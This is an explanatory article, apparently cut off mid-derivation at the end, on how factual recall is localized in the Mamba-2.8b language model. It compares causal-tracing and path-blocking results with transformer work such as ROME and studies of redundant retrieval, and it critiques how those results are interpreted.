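# Localizing and editing factual associations in Mamba language models

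## How do transformers recall facts, and how is Mamba built differently?

Mamba is a family of language models that read text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size, as recurrent networks do. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) presented it as an alternative to the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model of the time. Like a transformer, a Mamba model learns many facts from its training text. For example, given "Michael Jordan professionally played", it continues with "basketball". Localizing this factual association means finding the internal computations that produce that word. Editing it means changing the model's weights so that the model produces a different word, ideally without disturbing anything else it has learned.

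Both lines of research developed through work on transformers, and their findings concern attention heads and MLP layers, which Mamba lacks. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) therefore tests whether those findings also hold in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters.

### Facts, tokens and the residual stream

In this literature, a fact consists of a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport) and an attribute (basketball), which many papers call the object. The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the attribute next. This is a narrow notion of knowledge, but it makes recall easy to measure as the probability the model assigns to one word.

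Strictly speaking, it is the probability of one token. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For instance, Mamba-2.8b's tokenizer cuts "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el". Two positions in the prompt matter most. The last subject token is the final token of the subject's name ("Jordan", or "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower"). It is the first position with access to the full name, because these models are autoregressive, meaning that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The last prompt token is the final token of the prompt ("played"), where the model predicts the next token.

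Each token begins as a vector of d numbers, called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and each token has its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last prompt token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Because each layer only adds to the stream, an experimenter can remove or replace one layer's contribution at one token and see how this affects the answer.

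A model can arrive at "basketball" in two ways. If the prompt has already mentioned that Jordan played basketball, the model can copy the word. Gu and Dao test this ability with a task in which a pair such as "Harry Potter" appears once and the model must produce "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens, and Mamba still solved the task perfectly on sequences of about a million. They call this "associative recall", but it doesn't use stored knowledge, so success at it is no evidence of where the weights hold facts. In factual recall, the prompt doesn't contain the attribute, and the model has to produce it from what training left in the weights. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) uses "factual recall" in the same sense.

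### The transformer account

Each layer of a transformer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). If h_i is the residual stream at token i, a layer computes

new h_i = h_i + attn_i + mlp_i

Only attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight and computes a weighted sum of vectors from those tokens. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector at token i by a matrix that expands it, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to d numbers. Information from other tokens can affect the MLP's output at token i only if attention has already moved it there.

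In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used this separation to argue that facts are stored in specific places in the model. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, and their main tool was causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name and then restores internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15, a middle layer, recovered 8.7 of those points, or nearly half the loss.

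Meng and colleagues then measured the contributions of the MLPs and attention separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last prompt token. They also restored a clean vector while holding the later MLPs at their spoiled values. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that an early vector helps only because the MLPs above it turn it into something useful. Holding attention at its spoiled values did not cause this loss.

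From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, MLPs in the middle layers receive a vector that encodes the subject at its last token and output remembered properties of that subject. These properties add up in the residual stream over several layers, and attention in the high layers copies the sum to the last prompt token. The researchers also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well. To test the hypothesis on the weights themselves, they developed ROME, which rewrites one fact through a small change to one MLP matrix.

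This left open how the model picks the right property. Jordan has a birthplace, a team and a height as well as a sport, and the MLPs at "Jordan" have no access to the later words "professionally played". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this question in GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion). It used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which the model completed correctly.

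Geva and colleagues applied the model's own output step to the vector at the last subject token, as though it came from the final layer, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. With the subject's token embeddings, even the best single token of a name reached only 19.3 percent on average in GPT-2, so the model adds most of this material as it processes the subject. They call this process subject enrichment. When they deleted the updates of ten consecutive early MLPs at the last subject token, the share in GPT-2 fell by about 88 percent, while deleting attention updates lowered it by less than 30 percent.

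Next they cut the attention links from the last prompt token to other tokens, a few layers at a time. Cutting the links to the tokens that express the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent. Cutting the links to the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent, at higher layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before the subject's attributes do, and it can help determine which attributes attention passes on.

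The last step is extraction. For 68.2 percent of the prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention update at the last prompt token had the final answer as its top-ranked token, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP updates. Attention does more than copy the subject's vector, since the answer ranked around 1,000th there on average and attention moved it up to first place. When Geva and colleagues gave attention an early, unenriched version of the subject's vector, the extraction rate dropped by as much as half, so extraction depends on the earlier enrichment.

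Sen Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba with the account that the two papers give together. In that account, MLPs write many attributes into the stream at the last subject token, the relation travels to the last prompt token, and attention then moves the matching attribute there. The papers partly disagree about where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues hold that the MLPs store them and that attention moves the information. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head already link the subject to the attribute. They concluded that attention holds facts as well, and that the early MLPs matter along with the middle ones.

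The measurements also have limits. Geva and colleagues point out that reading a middle-layer vector with the final layer's output step is an approximation, and that it is least reliable in the early layers. Cutting the links between tokens in a few layers does not stop information that already passed between them in earlier layers. The account also came from GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated the analysis on several transformer families and confirmed the importance of early MLPs in GPT-style models, but in models based on Qwen it found facts concentrated more in attention than in the MLPs. Since transformers with the same two components can differ this much, Mamba could not be assumed to follow the GPT pattern.

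### Inside a Mamba block

A Mamba model is a stack of identically structured blocks. Gu and Dao designed the block by merging an earlier recurrent layer and the transformer's MLP into one layer. The description below covers the original block, Mamba-1; Mamba-2 and later designs change parts of it. The notation follows Sen Sharma and colleagues, who leave out the normalization steps between blocks.

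The block takes in the residual stream h_i and sends it down two paths. On the main path, a matrix W_a doubles its width:

a_i = W_a h_i

W_a has 2d rows and d columns, so a_i has 2d numbers, which one can think of as 2d separate channels. A short convolution then mixes each channel over four neighbouring tokens, the current one and the three before it, and a nonlinear function called SiLU (a number times its own sigmoid) follows:

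c_i = SiLU(Conv(a_(i−3), a_(i−2), a_(i−1), a_i))

This already moves information between tokens, though only over a short distance. "Eiffel Tower" is four tokens long, so c at "Tower" can draw on the entire name.

The long-range movement comes next, in the state-space recurrence, or SSM (state space model). Every channel keeps a small memory, z. Gu and Dao write it as h, the letter that Sen Sharma and colleagues use for the residual stream. At each token the block shrinks the old memory, adds something from the current input, and reads out a result:

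z_i = Ā_i z_(i−1) + B̄_i c_i

s_i = C_i z_i

In Mamba-2.8b the memory of one channel is 16 numbers. Ā_i sets how much of each number survives from one token to the next, B̄_i how strongly the new input enters, and C_i how the 16 numbers combine into the output of the channel. (The capital letters are parameters of the recurrence and have nothing to do with the vectors a and c.) Ā_i and B̄_i both depend on a step size Δ_i:

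Ā_i = exp(Δ_i A)

B̄_i = (Δ_i A)⁻¹ (exp(Δ_i A) − I) Δ_i B_i

Here A is a diagonal matrix of learned decay rates and I is the identity matrix. The entries of A start training at −1, −2, −3 and so on. With Δ at 0.1, the slowest of the 16 numbers to decay keeps exp(−0.1) of its value at each token, about 90 percent, and the fastest keeps exp(−1.6), about 20 percent. A single channel can therefore keep some information for many tokens and other information for only a few.

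The word "selective" in the paper's title refers to Δ, B and C. In earlier state-space models these were constants, so every token decayed the memory and entered it according to the same rule, whatever the token was. In Mamba the block computes all three afresh from the current input. Gu and Dao show what this amounts to in the simplest case, with one number of memory per channel, A = −1 and B = 1. The recurrence then becomes

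z_i = (1 − λ_i) z_(i−1) + λ_i c_i

where λ_i lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current input. If λ_i is near 0, the token passes by and leaves the memory almost untouched. If it is near 1, the token wipes out what was there and takes its place. At a steady 0.1, about 73 percent of the old content would remain after three tokens.

Gu and Dao tested how much selection matters by training two-layer models to reproduce 16 tokens scattered at random positions among filler in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Accuracy was 56.4 percent with a non-selective recurrence inside the Mamba block and 99.8 percent with the selective one. This matters for factual recall because a selective model can, in principle, store a subject's name in memory and keep later words from overwriting it.

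Meanwhile the second path computes a gate. It runs straight from the residual stream and skips both the convolution and the recurrence:

g_i = SiLU(W_g h_i)

W_g has the same shape as W_a, 2d by d, so g_i also has 2d numbers. The block multiplies s_i and g_i entry by entry, and a third matrix, W_o, with d rows and 2d columns, brings the product back to the width of the residual stream:

o_i = W_o (s_i ⊗ g_i)

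new h_i = h_i + o_i

The symbol ⊗ stands for the entry-by-entry product. A channel whose gate is near zero contributes nothing at this token, whatever its memory contains.

The convolution and the recurrence (the Conv + SSM path) together do the job that attention does in a transformer: they are the only way information moves from one token to another. Attention keeps every earlier token available to later ones, so its memory use grows with the text. A Mamba block keeps only 16 numbers for each of its 2d channels, however long the text gets. When the model reaches "played", it can't look back at the vector at "Jordan". It has only what earlier blocks stored in their memories as they processed the name, plus whatever is still within the convolutions' reach.

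### Two models of the same size

Sen Sharma and colleagues ran their experiments on Mamba-2.8b, the largest model in the family at the time, and repeated them on the transformer Pythia-2.8b. Gu and Dao trained Mamba with the same dataset, tokenizer and number of tokens (300 billion) as the Pythia models, so a difference in how the two recall facts is unlikely to come from their training data.

Pythia-2.8b and Mamba-2.8b both have a residual stream of 2,560 numbers. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the transformer family, lists 32 layers for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, as does the model card of EleutherAI's *pythia 12b*. Mamba-2.8b has 64 blocks, and the configuration of xiuyul's fine-tuned version, *mamba-2.8b-zephyr*, lists the same depth and width. The doubling is deliberate, since two Mamba blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer. If d is the width of the residual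 stream, the three large matrices of a Mamba block have 2d² entries each, or 6d² in all, while a transformer layer has about 12d² in its attention and MLP together.

| | Pythia-2.8b | Mamba-2.8b |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 32 layers | 64 blocks |
| Width of the residual stream (d) | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Large matrices, per layer or block | about 12d² = 78.6 million entries | 6d² = 39.3 million entries |
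| Large matrices, whole model | about 2.52 billion entries | about 2.52 billion entries |
| Route between tokens | attention | convolution and recurrence |
| Separate module for one token at a time | MLP | none |

In Mamba-2.8b, W_a and W_g are each 5,120 by 2,560, and W_o is 2,560 by 5,120. Block 40 of Mamba is at about the same relative depth as layer 20 of Pythia, so their layer numbers can't be compared directly. Mamba-2.8b averages 63.3 percent on the benchmarks that Gu and Dao report, and Pythia-2.8b averages 59.1 percent. The gap is modest, but it could be part of the reason if Mamba turns out to recall a fact more sharply.

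### Where could recall sit?

The account of factual recall in transformers depends on being able to separate attention from the MLP. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, the MLP processes it, and each adds its own update to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues could therefore restore the output of one while leaving the other corrupted, which led them to attribute recall to the MLPs.

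A Mamba block adds a single update, o_i, to the residual stream. This update combines the jobs that attention and the MLP do separately in a transformer. Gu and Dao describe the block as a gated MLP (the SwiGLU type, common in recent transformers) with a convolution and a recurrence inserted into one branch. Mamba therefore contains the parts of an MLP, but they surround the components that move information between tokens, and their output is never added to the residual stream separately.

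Any of the three matrices could plausibly be where the weights store a fact. W_g is the most like an MLP in one respect, because the gate at a token depends only on that token's vector and never enters the recurrence. However, the gate can only scale the other branch's output. W_o resembles the second matrix of an MLP, which ROME edits in transformers, because both turn a wide inner vector into an update to the residual stream, but W_o's input already contains information from earlier tokens. W_a also works on one token at a time, but its output goes into the convolution and the recurrence, so any change to that output also affects later tokens.

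Gu and Dao tested a variant that alternates Mamba blocks with standard MLPs, which restores a separate module for processing individual tokens. It did slightly worse than the plain stack of Mamba blocks, so Mamba evidently does not need such a module to model language well. But we also cannot determine from overall prediction error which weights recall facts instead.

Training may also create a separation that the design lacks. In the simple case above, a block whose λ is close to 1 holds little in memory besides the current input, so apart from the short convolution it behaves much like an MLP at that token. A block whose λ stays small mostly carries old content forward. Some blocks could therefore specialize in adding attributes and others in transport, which would divide the two roles by depth instead of by module. The equations are equally compatible with every block doing some of both,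 and the only way to find out is to intervene on the states of a trained model.

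## Does recall in Mamba concentrate in middle layers at the last subject token?

Sen Sharma and colleagues intervened on the trained model with a version of causal tracing that swaps the prompt's subject for another instead of adding noise. Many papers call the technique activation patching.

### Three runs of the model

In the clean run, the model reads "Michael Jordan professionally played", and the experimenter saves its internal states at every token and every layer. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same prompt with a different athlete, "Pelé professionally played". It now answers "soccer" and assigns "basketball" a low probability. The patched run uses the Pelé prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one state with its saved counterpart from the clean run. For example, the vector at "Jordan" after block 20 might replace the vector at the last token of "Pelé" after block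 20. The model then computes everything else as usual.

If the probability of "basketball" rises, the copied vector must carry information that matters for the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues express the size of the rise as a fraction, the indirect effect:

indirect effect = (patched probability − corrupted probability) / (clean probability − corrupted probability)

All three probabilities are for the clean answer, "basketball". Suppose, using invented numbers, that its probability is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the patched run. The swap lowered the probability by 0.75 and the patch raised it by 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. A value of 0 means that restoring the state made no difference, and a value of 1 means that it returned the probability to its clean-run level.

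Patching Mamba after block 20 replaces only one vector. The first 20 blocks have already written information about Pelé, the wrong athlete, into their memories, and later tokens still read those memories. A large indirect effect therefore means that the restored vector outweighs this conflicting information.

### Why swap the subject instead of adding noise?

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend swapping the subject wherever possible. They worry that noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training, which may break the mechanism under study.

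Some of Zhang and Nanda's evidence comes from a different task in GPT-2 small. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary", and a few late attention heads copy the name. On ordinary prompts, these heads give the right name 58 percent of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads switched to the other name and otherwise worked as before. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the names, with 26 percent on one and 21 percent on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct the copying brought back all of the right answer's lead over the other name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

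In factual recall, the choice between noise and swapped subjects also affects how localized the result looks. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise but no salient peak with swapping. Across their settings, the peak under noise was two to five times as high. They don't conclude that the noise results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. Still, the numbers Meng and colleagues obtained for GPT-2 XL using noise are a poor baseline for Mamba. A fair comparison needs a transformer tested with swapped subjects, which is why the results for Pythia-2.8b matter.

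Swapping the subject also limits what the experiment can detect, because patching between two prompts traces only the differences between them, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Swapping Jordan for Pelé traces the information that tells one athlete from another. Both prompts ask for an athlete's sport, so a state that carries only the information "the answer is a sport" is the same in both runs, and restoring it changes nothing, even if the model relies on it heavily. To trace how a model processes the relation, one would keep the subject and change the question, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of".

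Sen Sharma and colleagues sampled 400 facts from six of the 26 factual relations in RELATIONS, a dataset of 47 relations. The six are the city where a place is, the capital of a country, a person's occupation, an athlete's sport, a company's headquarters and the company behind a product. The researchers paired each fact with a random fact from the same relation that had a different subject and answer.

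### The early site and the late site

Sen Sharma and colleagues first restored one residual stream vector at a time and averaged the indirect effects over the 400 facts. They found large effects at an early site, at the last subject token in the early to middle layers, and a late site, at the last prompt token in the late layers.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable. After block 64, the model computes its prediction from the vector at the last prompt token, so restoring that vector always gives an indirect effect of exactly 1. Restoring the last subject token after block 64 always gives 0, because no further block can pass the information on. The effect must therefore shift from the subject to the end of the prompt somewhere within the 64 blocks. The experiment can show at which layers this happens, how abruptly, and whether the tokens in between matter.

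In Mamba-2.8b, restoring the state at the last subject token has a strong effect up to about layer 46. Above that layer, the effect is negligible, while restoring the state at the last prompt token recovers the answer almost fully. These results are averages over 400 facts, so the sharp change means that most facts move from the subject token to the last prompt token at about the same depth. If some moved at layer 25 and others at layer 55, the average would change gradually, even if each fact moved in one step.

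The lack of a third region, at the tokens between the subject and the end of the prompt, is harder to interpret. Information about Jordan can pass the token "professionally" inside the blocks' internal states, which the experimenter doesn't patch, without leaving much trace in that token's residual stream. Weak effects at that token therefore show only that its residual stream is not critical.

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) provides further support for the handover by removing information from otherwise normal runs instead of restoring it. The researchers cut the flow from the subject tokens to the last prompt token over nine layers at a time, using 672 facts that all of their main models completed correctly. In both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, the probability of the right answer dropped notably when the cut was in the late-intermediate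 layers. Restoring a state tests whether it is enough to bring back the answer, while removing information tests whether the model needs it. Both interventions show the subject's information reaching the end of the prompt well above the middle of the stack.

### Is the separation sharper than in a transformer?

Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the same experiments on Pythia-2.8b and found a similar division between early and late layers. They compared plots for the two models and judged the division to be sharper in Mamba. They do not say at which layer it occurs in Pythia, and they do not measure its sharpness, for example by counting the layers over which the effect at the last prompt token rises.

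Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so its layer 46 corresponds to Pythia's layer 23, 72 percent of the way up. A handover that takes four layers covers about 6 percent of Mamba's depth and twice that share of Pythia's.

This difference in depth becomes a problem when the experiment restores the outputs of individual modules instead of the residual stream. One module contributes little, and in Pythia restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output "barely shows visible patterns". Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore restored these outputs in windows of 10 neighbouring layers, and they also used windows of 10 for the states inside Mamba's blocks.

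| | Mamba-2.8b | Pythia-2.8b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in a window | 10 of 64 | 10 of 32 |
| Share of the depth | 16 percent | 31 percent |
| Window of equal relative size | 10 | 5 |

A window acts like a moving average. If the modules of both models abruptly stopped contributing at the same relative depth, windows spanning that point would include both active and inactive layers, so the plotted effect would decline gradually over about 10 layers. On a scale of relative depth, Pythia's decline would look twice as gradual as Mamba's, even though the two models behaved identically.

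Windows can also make an effect look larger than the individual layers justify. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the peak effect of restoring several MLPs together with the sum of their separate effects. When they corrupted the input with noise, the joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that a window also keeps corrupted information from flowing through the layers it covers, and that several layers may do together what none of them can do alone. Endy and colleagues found a related problem in their smallest models, where a nine-layer window covers 37.5 percent of the layers. They report that knockout hurt these models much more than the larger ones, and they recommend smaller windows for smaller models.

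So the module plots cannot establish that Mamba separates its layers more sharply than Pythia. The residual stream plots are better evidence, because the experimenters restored one vector at a time in both models, but differences in confidence could still explain the contrast. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that causal tracing tends to give sharper results for facts to which the model assigns a high probability. The paper found a weaker early site in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. To check whether low confidence was responsible, the study grouped facts by the probability of the right answer in the clean run and compared the models within each group. The early site remained weaker in every group.

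Mamba-2.8b scores somewhat higher than Pythia-2.8b on benchmarks, so it may also give higher probability to the correct answers for the 400 facts. Dividing the indirect effect by the probability lost in the swap puts all facts on one scale but does not correct for this, because the profile across layers can still be sharper for facts with high clean probability. Grouping the facts by clean probability in the same way for both models would show how much of the difference between them remains.

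### Does the effect belong to one token?

In the residual stream, the early site covers much of Mamba's depth, so the evidence that recall concentrates at particular tokens is stronger than the evidence that it concentrates in particular layers. Even the evidence for tokens depends partly on how the experimenter measures the effect.

Sen Sharma and colleagues measured probabilities, but Zhang and Nanda prefer the difference between logits, the scores a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. In the Jordan example, this is the score of "basketball" minus the score of "soccer". When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL after swapping subjects, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference.

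An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. One state restores a third of the gap, raising the logit difference to −1, and another restores two thirds, raising it to 1. In logits, the second state has twice the effect of the first. Converted to probabilities, the indirect effects are about 0.24 and 0.76, so the second state has three times the effect. Probability makes moderate effects look small and large effects look dominant. The GPT-2 result concerns MLP outputs in a transformer, so the figure of 4.33 does not carry over to Mamba. But the result is a reason to expect that measuring the early site in logits would give more weight to the other tokens of the name.

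The length of the subject may also matter. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* tested 100 prompts with single-token subjects and found that the effect grew at the token right after the subject in every transformer tested. The paper suggests that a model can gather knowledge over several tokens when the subject is long, but does part of this at the next token when the subject is a single token. Sen Sharma and colleagues average over subjects of different lengths, which could hide such a shift in Mamba.

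### Carrying information and storing a fact

On their project page, Sen Sharma and colleagues write that the early site "suggests that the LM stores the fact in these states". Taken literally, this can't be right, because the model computes the states afresh for each prompt and only the weights persist between prompts. The claim would have to be that the weights of the blocks around the early site turn "Michael Jordan" into "basketball", and the residual-stream experiment does not test this.

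The difficulty is that a restored vector contains the results of all the layers below it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and promotes "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output brings back the answer. Restoring the head's output alone does nothing, because the neuron also needs the word "Peace", which is still corrupted. An experimenter who only restored states would find the neuron and miss the head, although the circuit needs both.

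Likewise, the vector at "Jordan" after block 40 includes everything that the first 40 blocks wrote there. It could already contain "basketball", along with other things the model has learned about Jordan, as the enrichment account of Geva and colleagues would predict. Or it could contain little more than the person's identity, which the model would then move to the last prompt token near layer 46, where the 18 remaining blocks would retrieve the sport. Restoring the vector would bring back "basketball" in both cases, since it contains all the information about the subject that the model needs.

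The late site doesn't show which blocks produce the attribute either. An indirect effect near 1 just above layer 46 shows that the prediction at the last prompt token requires no further information from the subject, but the answer may not yet be there in finished form. The residual-stream results therefore support only the claim that, for most of Mamba's depth, the information that distinguishes Jordan from Pelé is available at the last subject token, and that the model later uses it at the end of the prompt. Finding the blocks that produce the attribute requires separating their contributions, for instance by restoring a vector while blocking particular paths above it.

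### Redundant retrieval in transformers

Even if we separate contributions well, we might not find one place for each fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) studied which layers have to process a subject before a model can produce an attribute. The paper tested two transformers, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly.

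Their procedure has two steps. The first finds the earliest layer by which the model has processed the name enough to complete a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". To test a layer, they copy its vectors at "Angela Merkel" into all higher layers, so that those layers can't process them further. If the model still answers "German", the processing up to that layer is enough.

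The second step removes layers below that point. The vectors for "Angela Merkel" pass directly from one chosen layer to another, while the layers in between receive vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the skipped layers. Starting from the embeddings, the search takes the longest skip that preserves the answer, then repeats from there until it has a short sequence of layers that suffices, which Hochman and colleagues call a path. They then repeat the search without the upper limit from the first step, to see whether higher layers can also produce the answer.

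| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which processing of the subject is enough | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of a path, counting the embeddings as a step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1 percent | 78.6 percent |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1 percent | 82.7 percent |
| Average length of an alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
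| Average layer at which an alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

For most facts, then, several layers take part in the retrieval, and another set of layers could replace them. In about a third of the prompts, the early steps of one path work with the later steps of the other. The final vectors alone are often not enough. Hochman and colleagues supplied them only to the layers above the end of the path and gave all lower layers the vectors for Bill Gates. LLaMA then lost the answer in 44.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 56.05 percent, so later tokens evidently also draw on the subject's vectors from earlier layers.

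How strongly this counts against localized storage depends on whether the model uses the alternative paths in normal operation, which Hochman and colleagues acknowledge they don't know. The paths work when an experimenter forces the model to rely on them, but they may be leftovers from training. Their depth also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of the path's own latest vector instead of vectors for Bill Gates, the alternative paths were about as long as before, but ended on average at layer 17.73 in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen. The search follows only one route at a time and is likely to miss many paths, so it probably underestimates redundancy.

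The results do not directly apply to Mamba, since both models are transformers. They also don't contradict the early site, because Hochman and colleagues always intervened at the subject's tokens and found redundancy among the layers at those tokens. Their argument does apply to the stronger reading of the Mamba results, in which particular middle blocks hold a given fact. Sen Sharma and colleagues restored the sum of everything the lower blocks had written, and this sum would look the same whether one block supplied the attribute, many supplied parts of it, or some supplied it redundantly.

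Mamba's structure at least permits such redundancy, because information in the residual stream can bypass a block that contributes nothing to a particular fact. The procedure of Hochman and colleagues requires only this stream, so it could run on Mamba nearly unchanged. Its first step would be especially useful, because layer 46 marks only the point where the answer stops depending on the vector at the last subject token. The blocks could have finished processing the name long before that. In LLaMA, about the first seventh of the layers was enough to process the subject, yet replacing the subject's vectors above that point with another subject's still destroyed the answer in 99.5 percent of cases.

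## Which parts of a Mamba block carry the recall?

To separate the contributions within a block, Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the causal tracing on three states inside the blocks of Mamba-2.8b: s, the output of the Conv + SSM path; g, the gate; and o, the update that the block adds to the residual stream. One equation connects them:

o = W_o (s ⊗ g)

Most of the difficulty in interpreting the results comes from the multiplication of s by g.

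### Restoring one state at a time

The researchers used the same 400 facts and restored one kind of state at a time, at one token and in windows of ten blocks. Restoring o gave almost the same results as restoring the residual stream, with large indirect effects at both the early and the late site. Restoring s had a large effect only at the late site. Restoring g had a very weak effect at the early site and an even weaker one at the late site.

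The result for s is consistent with s moving information between tokens. In the clean run, the recurrence at "played" reads memories that contain information about Jordan. Copying s at that token into the corrupted run also copies this information, even though all the earlier tokens in that run come from the prompt about Pelé. Attention outputs in GPT models show a similar pattern.

In Pythia-2.8b, restoring MLP outputs has an effect at the early site but not at the late site, which makes the MLPs the natural candidates for recall. No state in Mamba shows this pattern. Restoring the update o has an effect at both sites. Restoring g has more effect at the early site, but too little to explain recall alone.

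### Blocking a path

Sen Sharma and colleagues then turned to path blocking, which Meng and colleagues had used to distinguish the role of MLPs from that of attention in GPT-2 XL. To block s at the last subject token, an experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run the Pelé prompt and save s at the last token of "Pelé" in every block.
2. Run the Pelé prompt again, but replace the residual stream at that token after one block, say block 20, with the vector at "Jordan" from the clean run.
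3. In all the blocks above block 20, overwrite s at that token with the values saved in step 1.
4. Measure the indirect effect and compare it with the effect of the same restoration without step 3.

If the effect drops, the restored vector must have worked partly by changing s in the higher blocks. The researchers ran the same test on g and o, and repeated the experiment at the last prompt token.

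At the last subject token, blocking any of the three states significantly reduced the effect of restoring vectors before about layer 27 or 28. Blocking o reduced it most, followed by g and then s. At the last prompt token, blocking o or s significantly reduced the effect of restoring vectors in layers 47 to 50. Restoring vectors at that token in earlier layers has little effect even without blocking, because the information about the subject has not reached it yet.

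The first result helps to show how much processing at "Jordan" remains after a given block. Blocking o at a token only keeps the higher blocks from adding anything new about Jordan to the residual stream there. According to the block's equations, the restored vector still enters the memory of each higher block through W_a and the convolution, and later tokens can read it from that memory. If the answer survives, the vector already contained what later tokens need. On this reading, the blocks up to layer 27 or 28, a little over 40 percent of the depth, add most of what later tokens need at the last subject token, and later tokens continue to use that information up to about layer 46.

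The boundary is only approximate, because when o is blocked, the higher blocks still add the updates they computed for Pelé. A vector restored after block 10 is followed by 54 such updates, and one restored after block 30 by only 34, so these updates could cause some of the greater damage at low layers. Holding the blocked states at their average over many texts would at least avoid adding information about the wrong athlete.

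At the last prompt token, blocking s must remove an effect that the restored vector has at its own token, either as an input to the recurrence or by changing what the recurrence reads from memory. The recurrence can't be retrieving Jordan's sport from earlier tokens, because in this experiment those tokens all belong to the Pelé prompt. The evidence that s brings information about the subject to the end of the prompt comes from restoring s, as described above.

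### Does the evidence single out W_o?

Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that W_o is the strongest mediator at both sites, because blocking o did the most damage. But they note that blocking o also blocks s and g, which reach the residual stream only through o. The equivalent in a transformer would be to freeze attention and the MLP together. Because the comparison is between a block's whole output and the factors that produce it, the greater damage from blocking o is only weak evidence about the role of W_o itself.

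In the paper's appendix, Sen Sharma and colleagues try to isolate the effect of W_o by subtracting the separate effects of restoring s and g from the indirect effect of restoring o. The large effect at the late site cancels out, but a clear effect remains at the early site, which they attribute to W_o.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the block's equation. W_o is the same matrix in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, so restoring s and g together necessarily produces the clean o and has exactly the same effect as restoring o. The remainder therefore reflects how the effects of s and g combine, not a separate contribution from W_o.

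A toy case with a single channel shows how this can happen. Suppose s and g are both 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, and W_o passes their product on unchanged. The corruption then lowers the output from 9 to 1, a loss of 8.

| Intervention | s | g | Output | Units recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (corrupted run) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 8 |
| Restore s | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 8 |
| Restore g | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 of 8 |
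| Restore both, or restore o | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 of 8 |

The separate effects add up to 4, so the subtraction leaves 4 units, half of the total, even though W_o does nothing here. More generally, let s* and g* be the corrupted values, and let δs and δg be the differences between the clean and corrupted values. Then

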